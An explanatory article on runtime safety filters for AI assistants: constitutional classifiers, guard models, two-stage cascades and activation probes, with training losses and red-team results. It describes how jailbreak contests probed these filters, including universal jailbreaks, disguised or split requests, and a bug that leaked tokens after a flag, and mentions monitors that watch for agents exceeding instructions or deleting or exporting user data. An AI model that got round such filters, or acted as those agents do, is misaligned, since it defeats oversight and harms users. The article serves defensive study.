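# Runtime scanning of AI prompts and responses, with referral to human reviewers

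## What runtime scanning is and the path of a request through it

Runtime scanning is the automatic reading of messages to and from an AI assistant while it is in everyday use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, run filters that do this on their own products, and Meta has published one that other companies can install. The assistant is a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The filters are separate programs around that model. They can stop an answer before the user finishes reading it, and some of what they catch eventually reaches a human reviewer.

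Most of these filters are classifiers. A classifier reads text, or another model's internal state, and returns a score for how likely that material is to be harmful. It may score the user's prompt, the model's response, or both together.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a nursing student asks an assistant how snake venom led to a drug for high blood pressure. The question is ordinary, but it concerns a toxin that acts on the human body. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the history of this drug, captopril, as an example of dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses.

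*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design built at Anthropic in which a classifier first judges the incoming prompt on its own. The developer sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts. If the threshold is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the prompt scores 0.2 (both numbers are invented), the prompt passes.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Most assistants show tokens on the screen as the model produces them, which developers call streaming. A filter that waited for the complete answer would prevent streaming, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained an output classifier that scores, at every token, how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful. If a score exceeds the threshold, the stream stops. The later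 design by Cunningham and colleagues checks the tokens in batches and reads them alongside the prompt, which makes it an exchange classifier. A paragraph on how captopril lowers blood pressure should keep the student's score low, while instructions for isolating the toxic part of the venom would presumably raise it.

When a score passes the threshold, the system flags the exchange. The flag only marks it, and separate software has to act on the flag. In a public contest, Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their filters, and one participant seemed to have beaten the system entirely. The classifier had in fact flagged the harmful content correctly, but an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag.

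What happens after a flag varies by company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model released in September 2026, describes small classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, for higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. The stream then either resumes or ends, and our student would notice a brief pause at most.

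All conversations also go through a fast topical classifier, which determines only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A conversation about snake venom might well count. Content on either topic then goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to place a response within a written list of threats. The system blocks anything ranked as high risk on that list.

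At Anthropic, a flag on Claude Fable 5 triggers a fallback, in which Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers the request instead. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, so the student would very likely have received the weaker model's answer then. In August 2026 the company narrowed the filter, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Everyday health and educational questions now mostly get through, but toxicology still triggers the fallback, and an outsider can't be sure whether the filter would treat the venom question as educational or as toxicology.

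The exchange passes, the system stops it (with or without a fallback), or the case goes to a human reviewer, which is called referral. At OpenAI, nobody reads the conversation while the student waits. Referral generally comes afterward and concerns the account behind the conversation. Accounts that reach set risk levels may go to "deeper automated review and, in certain cases, manual review."

### Two words that cause confusion

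Developers use "escalation" for handing a conversation to either a person or another machine, and readers who miss this will badly overestimate how many conversations people read. When Cunningham and colleagues write that their system escalates suspicious exchanges, they mean that a classifier that uses little compute passes them to one that uses more. In one version of their system, about 10% of all traffic took that route, without human involvement. OpenAI likewise escalates content to its safety reasoner, and its "deeper automated review" of accounts is another machine check that comes before any manual review.

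"Monitoring" is just as ambiguous. Everything in the student's case up to the referral is real-time blocking, because the filter can act before the answer is complete. Offline monitoring checks a conversation after the answer has been sent and blocks nothing. Anthropic's self-assessment, running since June 2026, is an example. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude produces a short safety assessment right after each response, that the user never sees it, and that a flag leads to further investigation while other safeguards do the blocking.

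Some systems fall in between. OpenAI's monitor for AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with software tools, runs alongside the agent's work without delaying it. The monitor can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem, but OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

### Filters and trained refusals

Before any filter is involved, developers train the assistant model itself to decline harmful requests. If the student had asked for help with a poisoning, the model would probably have written a refusal, and the student could not easily have told it from a stop by a filter. A trained refusal comes from the model that writes the answer, while the filter is a second system that can cut the answer off regardless of what that model was about to write.

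Developers use both because people find ways around trained refusals. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help it has been trained to withhold. Sharma and colleagues tested a model on jailbreak attempts seeking chemical-weapons information, which they had kept out of the classifiers' training. The model alone refused 14% of them, while the system with classifiers refused over 95%. The developer ran the test itself and used automated attacks, so the result is better evidence of the gap between the two set-ups than of how a patient human attacker would fare.

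The gap may have shrunk since. OpenAI reports that, with all filters off, Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on high-risk biology, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI's attacking programs wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier models. Even so, a model that resists this well without filters weakens the plainest argument for them, though it doesn't remove it. Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity prompts, so it did not refuse roughly one in twelve, and an attacker can keep trying.

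The better argument for a separate filter is that it can fail on different requests than the model does. Suppose the model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, a harmful answer gets through in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If the same tricks defeat both, the figure stays at 10% and the filter has added nothing. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, though it is hard to judge from outside how well this has worked.

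Filters are also easier to change. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers using a constitution, a set of written rules on which content is harmful and which is allowed. For its August update, Anthropic rewrote those rules for biology, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier. A developer can also set a filter differently for different customers. OpenAI's real-time system blocks some dual-use help that the model's own training would permit, but vetted researchers can apply for a looser setting.

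Trained refusals are still useful alongside a filter because a model can decline the dangerous half of a question and answer the rest, whereas a filter can only let an answer through or block it. The 2025 filtering system of Sharma and colleagues also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

### The four possible outcomes

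An exchange is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either flags it or doesn't. Here are ten invented exchanges, sorted accordingly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 1 (a plain request for help in buying a restricted chemical) | 1 (a similar request in vaguer words) | 2 |
| **Harmless** | 2 (the venom question; a question about a lab result) | 6 (recipes, homework, a cover letter and so on) | 8 |

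Two exchanges in ten are harmful, so the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags, here two out of eight, or 25%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses, here one out of two, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here one out of three.

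The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that are flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the table, the false-positive rate is only 25%, even though two of the three flags are mistakes. With real traffic, an even larger share of flags can be mistakes at the same false-positive rate, because harmful requests are much rarer than in the table. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled the prompts that users sent to OpenAI's models and found self-harm in 0.04% of them and hateful content with threats in 0.017%.

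To fill in such a table, someone has to decide what counts as harmful, and the answer isn't always the obvious one. Anthropic says its biology classifier blocks a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign. It counts those blocks as false positives even though it chose to accept them. *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that OpenAI's checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

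Developers often publish a cruder number, the refusal rate on production traffic, which is the share of real requests that the safeguards stop, rightly or wrongly. If every flag led to a stop, this rate would be 30% in the table. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their 2026 system.

### History

The earliest automatic filters were lists of forbidden words, which can't distinguish a threat from a news report that quotes one. Classifiers trained on labelled examples improved on this but still made some of the same mistakes. An early version of OpenAI's moderation model rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, and Markov and colleagues had to add specially made training examples to reduce the problem. Their 2022 model covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate scores for the most serious forms of the first three. Meta's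 filter for conversations with AI followed in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that existing moderation tools each enforced one fixed policy and treated the user's words and the assistant's words alike, although the user generally asks for help and the assistant gives it. They trained a small language model on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and kept the rest for testing. The model takes the policy as part of its input, judges either the prompt or the response, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" along with any categories violated. The score is the probability it assigns to that first word. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which followed in January 2025, focused on weapons capable of mass casualties and on determined attackers.

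### What developers scan for today

The filters that developers now describe in most detail cover a few very large-scale dangers. OpenAI's two-step scan checks all Astra conversations for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI restricts plainly malicious requests and also some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or, for users outside its vetted-access program, running large-scale automated searches for software flaws. Anthropic has classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and the research systems of Cunningham and colleagues also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

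A newer target is the assistant's own conduct, in which case the user may be the victim. OpenAI's monitor for agents looks for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or deleting things the user never asked it to delete.

OpenAI still tests Astra on the older categories of self-harm, violence and sexual content, although most of the scores it publishes for them describe the model with the filters off. For users under 18, it adds protections outside the model that limit what sensitive content they see. Anthropic's report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 covers a broader range. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* lists the report's seven areas as cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation, which is the copying of a model's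 abilities into another model. Anthropic disrupted these kinds of activity, but it may not have a separate real-time filter for each.

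## What the filter reads: the prompt, the response or the whole exchange

An input classifier reads only the user's prompt, so it can act before the model starts responding. An output classifier reads only the response, and an exchange classifier reads the two together.

The same sentence can be harmless after one prompt and worrying after another. Suppose a model answers, "She leaves at nine and is usually back by three." Nothing in that sentence would give an output classifier grounds to flag it, but the prompt would if the user had pasted in a neighbor's social media posts and asked when her house is empty. "The family is out until ten and the back window doesn't lock" looks like help for a burglar, but it is harmless if the user asked for a recap of a chapter from their own comic novel. An exchange classifier has the information to get both cases right, but an output classifier lacks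 the prompt it would need to do so reliably. An input classifier can't take the model's response into account. The model may well refuse the question about the neighbor, in which case there is no harmful answer to block.

Context has its limits as evidence, since the user writes the prompt and anyone can claim to be writing a novel.

### Building a constitutional classifier

Anthropic builds its classifiers by fine-tuning ordinary language models, which means training them further on labelled examples. Most of the work is in making these examples, and Sharma and colleagues had other language models write the harmful ones.

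They began with the constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponizing any chemical on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as ways to evade export controls and order screening. The much longer harmless part lists ordinary chemistry (common medications, the colors of fireworks, school laboratory work) and everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. It also lists phishing scams and counterfeit money, which are harmful, but this classifier covers only chemical weapons. It is supposed to let them through, which leaves them to the model's own training or to another filter.

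Some harmless entries reuse the vocabulary of the harmful ones, presumably to keep the classifier from reacting to the words alone. The harmful list includes purification and scaling up production, while the harmless list includes purifying natural gas and scaling up agriculture.

Next, a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes prompts for every category in the constitution, with both harmful and harmless answers to each. Another language model then removes accidental refusals, because even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would train the classifier to flag refusals as harmful.

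The researchers then augment the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, varying the standing instructions that come before the conversation, and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. These changes alter the form but keep the meaning, so the classifier has to learn the meaning. A helpful-only model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Sharma and colleagues warn that weak attack examples can make the classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack draws a harmful answer from an unprotected model. Finally, they add a large pool of harmless prompts and answers, which came from contractors and not from Claude's users.

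The fine-tuning itself differs between the two classifiers. The input classifier receives the whole prompt inside a fixed template and learns to produce a verdict as the next token. The output classifier has to give a verdict at every token, so it gets a small extra component that turns its internal state into a probability. Training minimizes this quantity:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over every token t of the answer

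Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after reading t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the penalty for a wrong probability. For a harmful answer it is −ln p_t, so a score of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61 and a score of 0.9 gives 0.11. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling, and λ sets its weight. Because y labels the whole answer, BCE penalizes a low score even on the opening words of a harmful one, so the classifier learns to predict from a partial answer whether the complete one will be harmful.

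Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of augmentation each generally improved detection. When the rules change, the developer has to generate new examples and retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026.

### The January 2025 experiment

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying outsiders for finding security flaws. About 183 took an active part, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times.

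The participants had ten fixed questions and were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. They knew the system's design. A language model graded their answers against a marking scheme that the researchers had derived from an unprotected model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average score. For most of the program, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had counted. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered.

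None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no single report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). This estimate relies on the time participants reported and may be too high.

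This is a good result, but it needs a large qualification because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks nearly half of everything is hard to beat simply because it blocks so much, and no company could sell access to it. The payment rule also gave participants little reason to keep improving an attack once it had passed the halfway mark. In the filter's favour, the top reports got much of their score from the way they were graded. For instance, very long answers gained points by touching on many items of the marking scheme. The researchers think the scores considerably overstate how useful these answers were.

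Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a project in which every step has to succeed to show why it matters whether one strategy answers all the questions or only some. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with fully detailed help and 50% with half the detail. Their best participant's results, read generously, correspond to full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, which gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, without safeguards and 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, with them. The proportional reduction grows with every further step, and the researchers put it at about five orders of magnitude for fifty steps. They call the model illustrative. In real projects, people notice a failed step, ask again and correct it, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

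They also replayed a sample of the contest's prompts against different set-ups. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with trained refusals only, 2% once an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. Most of the reduction came from reading the prompt. Even against a model with no safeguards, though, the same prompts succeeded only about 16% of the time, because many participants had altered the questions so much that even a full answer earned few points.

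In the automated test, the other half of the experiment, the share of blocked jailbreaks rose from 14% to over 95%. For this test the researchers built a new system that was less prone to blocking harmless requests. They expanded the harmless constitution substantially, fine-tuned the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than before, and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks combined published techniques, in-house techniques and transformations of the text, and were aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers discarded any attack that failed against a helpful-only model, then set aside 5,681 attempts whose techniques did not appear in the classifiers' training augmentations.

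An attack counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected answer, including two distinct harmful ones, and a final grader agreed that it addressed the question. This tested the filter more strictly than the contest did, where an answer needed half the score. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions. But the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to maximize detection on their own collection of jailbreaks, within limits on false positives, so the 95% figure may be somewhat inflated.

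### One classifier for the whole exchange

Content that is disguised or split into innocent-looking parts can mislead a filter that lacks context. The 2025 system had this weakness because its output classifier was designed to work without seeing the prompt. To compensate, Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that asked for disguised answers, but further testing over the next year showed that this wasn't enough.

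Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. They let their existing input classifier keep reading as the model wrote, rather than training a new one. They chose to read the whole exchange partly because a request that is hard to recognize in the prompt often becomes plain once the model starts to answer.

Human attackers then tried to get both systems to answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers counted a high-risk failure whenever a single attack drew more than five answers that each scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer.

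| | Separate input and output classifiers | One exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk failures | 13 | 2 |
| Failures per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack (self-reported) | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Compute | baseline | about 50% more |

The exchange classifier failed less than half as often per query. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures instead of two, so the counts alone are weak evidence of this. The longer search time also suggests an improvement, but it comes from a single attack.

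The old system also read responses with a small model, while the exchange classifier is the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which accounts for the extra 50%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model rather than the context. The two systems also guarded different assistants, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little, because earlier results suggest that how well the whole system holds up depends mostly on the classifier's strength. That seems reasonable, but a cleaner test would have compared the exchange classifier with an output classifier of the same size. Both systems used thresholds that refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI, so the newer one did not do better simply by refusing more.

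The extra computation was an obstacle, and the researchers' later versions reduced it by running a lightweight check first, so most traffic skips the more compute-intensive one.

An attacker who disguises a request to get past the filter may also get noticeably worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two of the attacks they had found, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The loss differed so much between the two, however, that a future attack might reduce accuracy less.

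### Models that read the policy

A constitutional classifier is trained on thousands of examples made from the rules in its constitution, and it has to infer what those rules allow because it isn't given the rules themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead takes in a written policy along with the text to be judged, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with that reasoning. It comes in two sizes, 20b and 120b, which anyone can download and modify. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models are based on an in-house tool, the Safety Reasoner, which was trained with rewards for matching the judgments of human experts.

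The company running the filter decides whether it reads a prompt, a response or a whole chat, and so how much context it gets. The company also chooses the labels. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few short examples near the boundary. The guide suggests keeping the policy to 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly a page, though the model can handle about 10,000. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and says accuracy drops a little with every additional policy in the same prompt. The verdict can be a 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a longer record with a short justification.

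The advantage is that operators can change the policy quickly. If a video game forum decides to ban posts about a new kind of cheating, it edits a paragraph of the policy and the filter applies the new rule from the next post on. OpenAI does this with its in-house version when it launches a model, starting with strict policies and relaxing them as it learns more about the risks.

The main drawbacks are lower accuracy and higher cost, and OpenAI is fairly open about both. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it judged the text correctly under every one. The 120b model scored 46.3%, the Safety Reasoner 52.2% and GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model of the time, 43.2%.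 Scores on this test can be much lower than a model's accuracy on a single policy. With five policies and an 86% chance of being right on each, a model would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on any one of them is unknown.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found something similar. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a filter without fine-tuning it, and in one version included 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run, even though they were built on a smaller model. That comparison is now old, and Sonnet, unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, had no special training in applying policies.

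The attached reasoning helps a reviewer understand why the filter flagged something, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy.

### Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and their successors

A guard model is a classifier that its developer publishes for others to run with their own assistants. *PGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model that works from the assistant's internal signals instead of its text, and compares it with standard guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, both released in 2025.

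Llama Guard 4 accepts text and images and has 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes two uses: judging a prompt, for which the model must be given the prompt without the response, and judging a response, for which it must be given both. Like the original Llama Guard, it returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the codes of any violated categories, which run from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of tools that run code).

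The descriptions of these categories are part of the text that the model reads, so a company can edit them. Some companies will have to, because the default description of S6 rules out specialized financial, medical or legal advice, and medical advice is most of what a health information service exists to provide. How closely the model follows such edits is less clear. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests models and guards, lists Llama Guard 4 as not supporting custom categories, and OpenAI's guide counts the Llama Guard family among models with fixed definitions. This is consistent with the descriptions being editable, since changing the wording does not change the model's training. A company that rewrites S6 should therefore test the result before relying on it.

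Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content that is harmful in some settings and acceptable in others. Controversial content counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The model also assigns a category and, for responses, indicates whether the assistant refused. Its nine categories include copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics", defined as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. One version classifies a complete text, and another scores the response token by token.

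The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the team assigned the middle label, "controversial". People and models had produced few controversial examples, so the team split its 1.19 million training examples in half. On each half, it trained a stricter model and a looser one by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, then applied both to the other half. It labelled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks cases where a slightly different training set would have changed the verdict. This is a sensible way to find borderline cases, but it isn't the same as asking people what they disagree about.

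The report's benchmark results show how much a model's score depends on the policy behind the test. They use the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which combines precision P and detection rate R and is high only if both are. The largest Qwen3Guard model was tested in strict and loose modes, which differ only in how they treat borderline cases. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

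The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for this model on English prompts, against 75.9 for Llama Guard 4 and 87.0 for PolyGuard, another open guard. But that average uses the better of the model's two modes on each benchmark. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. A company deploying the filter has to pick a mode before it knows what traffic will arrive, so 86 is the fairer number.

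| | Reads | Returns | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers | Prompt, response or both | A score | Rewrite the rules, generate new examples, retrain |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A written policy and any text | Whatever labels the policy asks for, with reasoning | Edit the policy |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompt, or prompt and response, with images | Safe or unsafe, with category codes | Edit the descriptions and test the effect |
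| Qwen3Guard | Prompt, or prompt and response | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with category and refusal | Switch modes; for anything else, retrain |

Newer guards mostly try to combine a built-in policy with an editable one. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that works as delivered and covers more than 80 specific types of risk, a list that a company can narrow, extend or replace while the model is in use. YuFeng-XGuard, also from 2026, accepts custom categories and explains its verdicts, and *TRACE* gives its training set as 2.8 million examples. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes small models that read a user's own numbered rules and name the ones that an AI agent has broken. Its developers report that the 4-billion-parameter version reached the right overall verdict 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another.

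### Independent tests

Guards are hard to compare fairly because one whose definition of harm differs from the benchmark's looks inaccurate even when it works as its developer intended. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards for local languages and settings, addressed this by giving gpt-oss-safeguard the Llama Guard policy and running Qwen3Guard in both modes.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is the most thorough test of policy reading so far. It pairs 1,000 invented conversations with 3,000 policies and asks each model to name every rule that a conversation broke. At the easiest level, the rules are independent of one another. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions. For example, a pharmacy's AI assistant might have a rule against stating doses, with an exception for doses printed on the package. The hardest level rewrites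 everything in made-up terms to simulate a policy unlike anything in the model's training.

| Exactly the right set of rules | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Made-up framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

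gpt-oss-safeguard fails almost completely when it is given a whole policy that contains exceptions. When it is given one rule at a time, along with the relevant context, it does about as well as it does without exceptions. The model can apparently apply individual rules but has trouble with how they combine. Checking rules one at a time avoids this problem but takes much more compute, because policies at the middle level have 29 rules on average and each rule needs its own run of the model for every conversation.

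Models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it, and even GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a statement it had only quoted or denied. Lists of forbidden words failed in the same way. Another common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't.

These scores understate how useful the models would be as filters. A conversation in the test breaks about six rules on average, and a model that finds five out of six scores zero, even though it would still have stopped the conversation. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and supplied the labels. Human experts agreed with the labels in over 90% of the cases they checked, which is decent but leaves room for error when a model must get every rule right. GPT-5.5 may have had a slight advantage because an older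 model from the same family helped build the test.

Another problem is that a model's scores can be too close together for a threshold to work well. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, the scores of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b bunched so close to 1 that the study's threshold lay within a hundred-millionth of 1. Some verdicts also changed when the model ran again on the same instruction, so the study used the majority of three runs. The bunching matters less to a company that only wants a yes or no, but one that wants a slightly stricter or looser filter has to reword the policy instead of adjusting the threshold.

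Running one of these models three times takes three times as much computing as running it once, and the models are already slow. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its launches, even though smaller classifiers sort content first in some domains.

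## Cheap checks first: activation probes and two-stage classification

A large classifier is expensive to run on every conversation because it is a language model and has to process the same text as the assistant. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that a monitor as capable as the assistant could double the cost of each request. Nearly all of that money would be spent checking harmless requests, such as those for recipes, homework help and cover letters.

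Two-stage classification avoids most of this computation. A small classifier checks all traffic, and a larger, more accurate one checks only the exchanges that the first one scores high. Viola and Jones used the same idea in 2001 to find objects in images. Their fast first check discarded most regions of an image before slower analysis began.

### Why the first stage can raise many false alarms

A false alarm from a single filter interrupts somebody's work, but one from the first stage of a two-stage system only uses some extra computing and perhaps adds a short delay, as long as the second stage clears the exchange.

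Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system receives a million harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones in a day. The first classifier flags 10% of the harmless exchanges and 99 of the harmful ones. If it were the only filter, it would block 100,000 harmless exchanges. In a two-stage system, a larger classifier rechecks the flagged exchanges. If it clears all but 500 of the harmless ones, the system blocks only those 500, and users don't notice the extra check on the rest.

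A harmful exchange that the smaller, first-stage classifier misses never reaches the larger one, so improving the second stage cannot recover it. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that it flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections.

### Where the money goes

Their first two-stage system used two language models, both exchange classifiers. They fine-tuned the larger one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller one from an internal model with about a third of the size and cost. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

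If the small classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the large one costs 3, the average cost per exchange is

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3

Running the large classifier on all traffic would cost 3 units, compared with 1.3 for the two stages together. The first stage accounts for 1 of those 1.3 units, or about 77%, because it runs on every exchange. Even sending nothing to the second stage would cut the total by only 23%, so any larger saving has to come from a cheaper first stage.

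This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier before it. Most of that saving came from the newer large classifier, which used about a third as much compute as the old one, partly because of better engineering. The two-stage arrangement accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

Paid attackers then tried to defeat it under rules like those for the earlier systems. In 569,000 attempts, they found five high-risk failures, meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions. That is 0.0088 failures per thousand attempts, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. This time, Cunningham and colleagues also gave the attackers practice questions with marking schemes and raised the top reward to $35,000. No attack answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's.

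According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The count of five therefore reflects only how the system held up against the program's participants. A well-resourced group could presumably do what those experts did.

### How an activation probe works

To make the first stage use less compute, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small language model with an activation probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the numbers the assistant computes internally.

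A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer takes in a long list of numbers and passes a transformed list to the next layer. These numbers, called activations, carry information about what the text means, and the model has to compute them anyway to write its answer. A probe reuses them, whereas a separate classifier has to process the text from scratch.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

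p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, and b is the constant. W and b are learned during training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A toy model has three activations, 0.5, −2 and 1, and its probe has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −4. The weighted activations and the constant add up to 1 + 2 + 0.5 − 4 = −0.5, which is called the logit, or raw score. The probe's estimated probability of harm is σ(−0.5), or 38%. A raw score of 0 corresponds to 50%, −5 to 0.7% and +5 to 99.3%.

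A real probe has many more weights. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from every layer of the model into one list, and found that the probe got worse as they used fewer layers. Even so, it needs only one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, which are the figures they use for an open Google model, Gemma 3 27B, this comes to

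2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents access to another developer's assistant can't add its own probe. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each.

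### Training a probe on whole conversations

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. Cunningham and colleagues changed ordinary training in two ways to deal with this.

They first smoothed the scores. During training, they replaced the raw score z_t at each token with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

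Without smoothing, a single token with an unusually high score could cause an entire answer to be flagged as harmful. Averaging means the score has to stay high over a stretch of text for the answer to be flagged.

They also changed the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that the most suspicious parts of an exchange count most:

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = e^(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s / τ)

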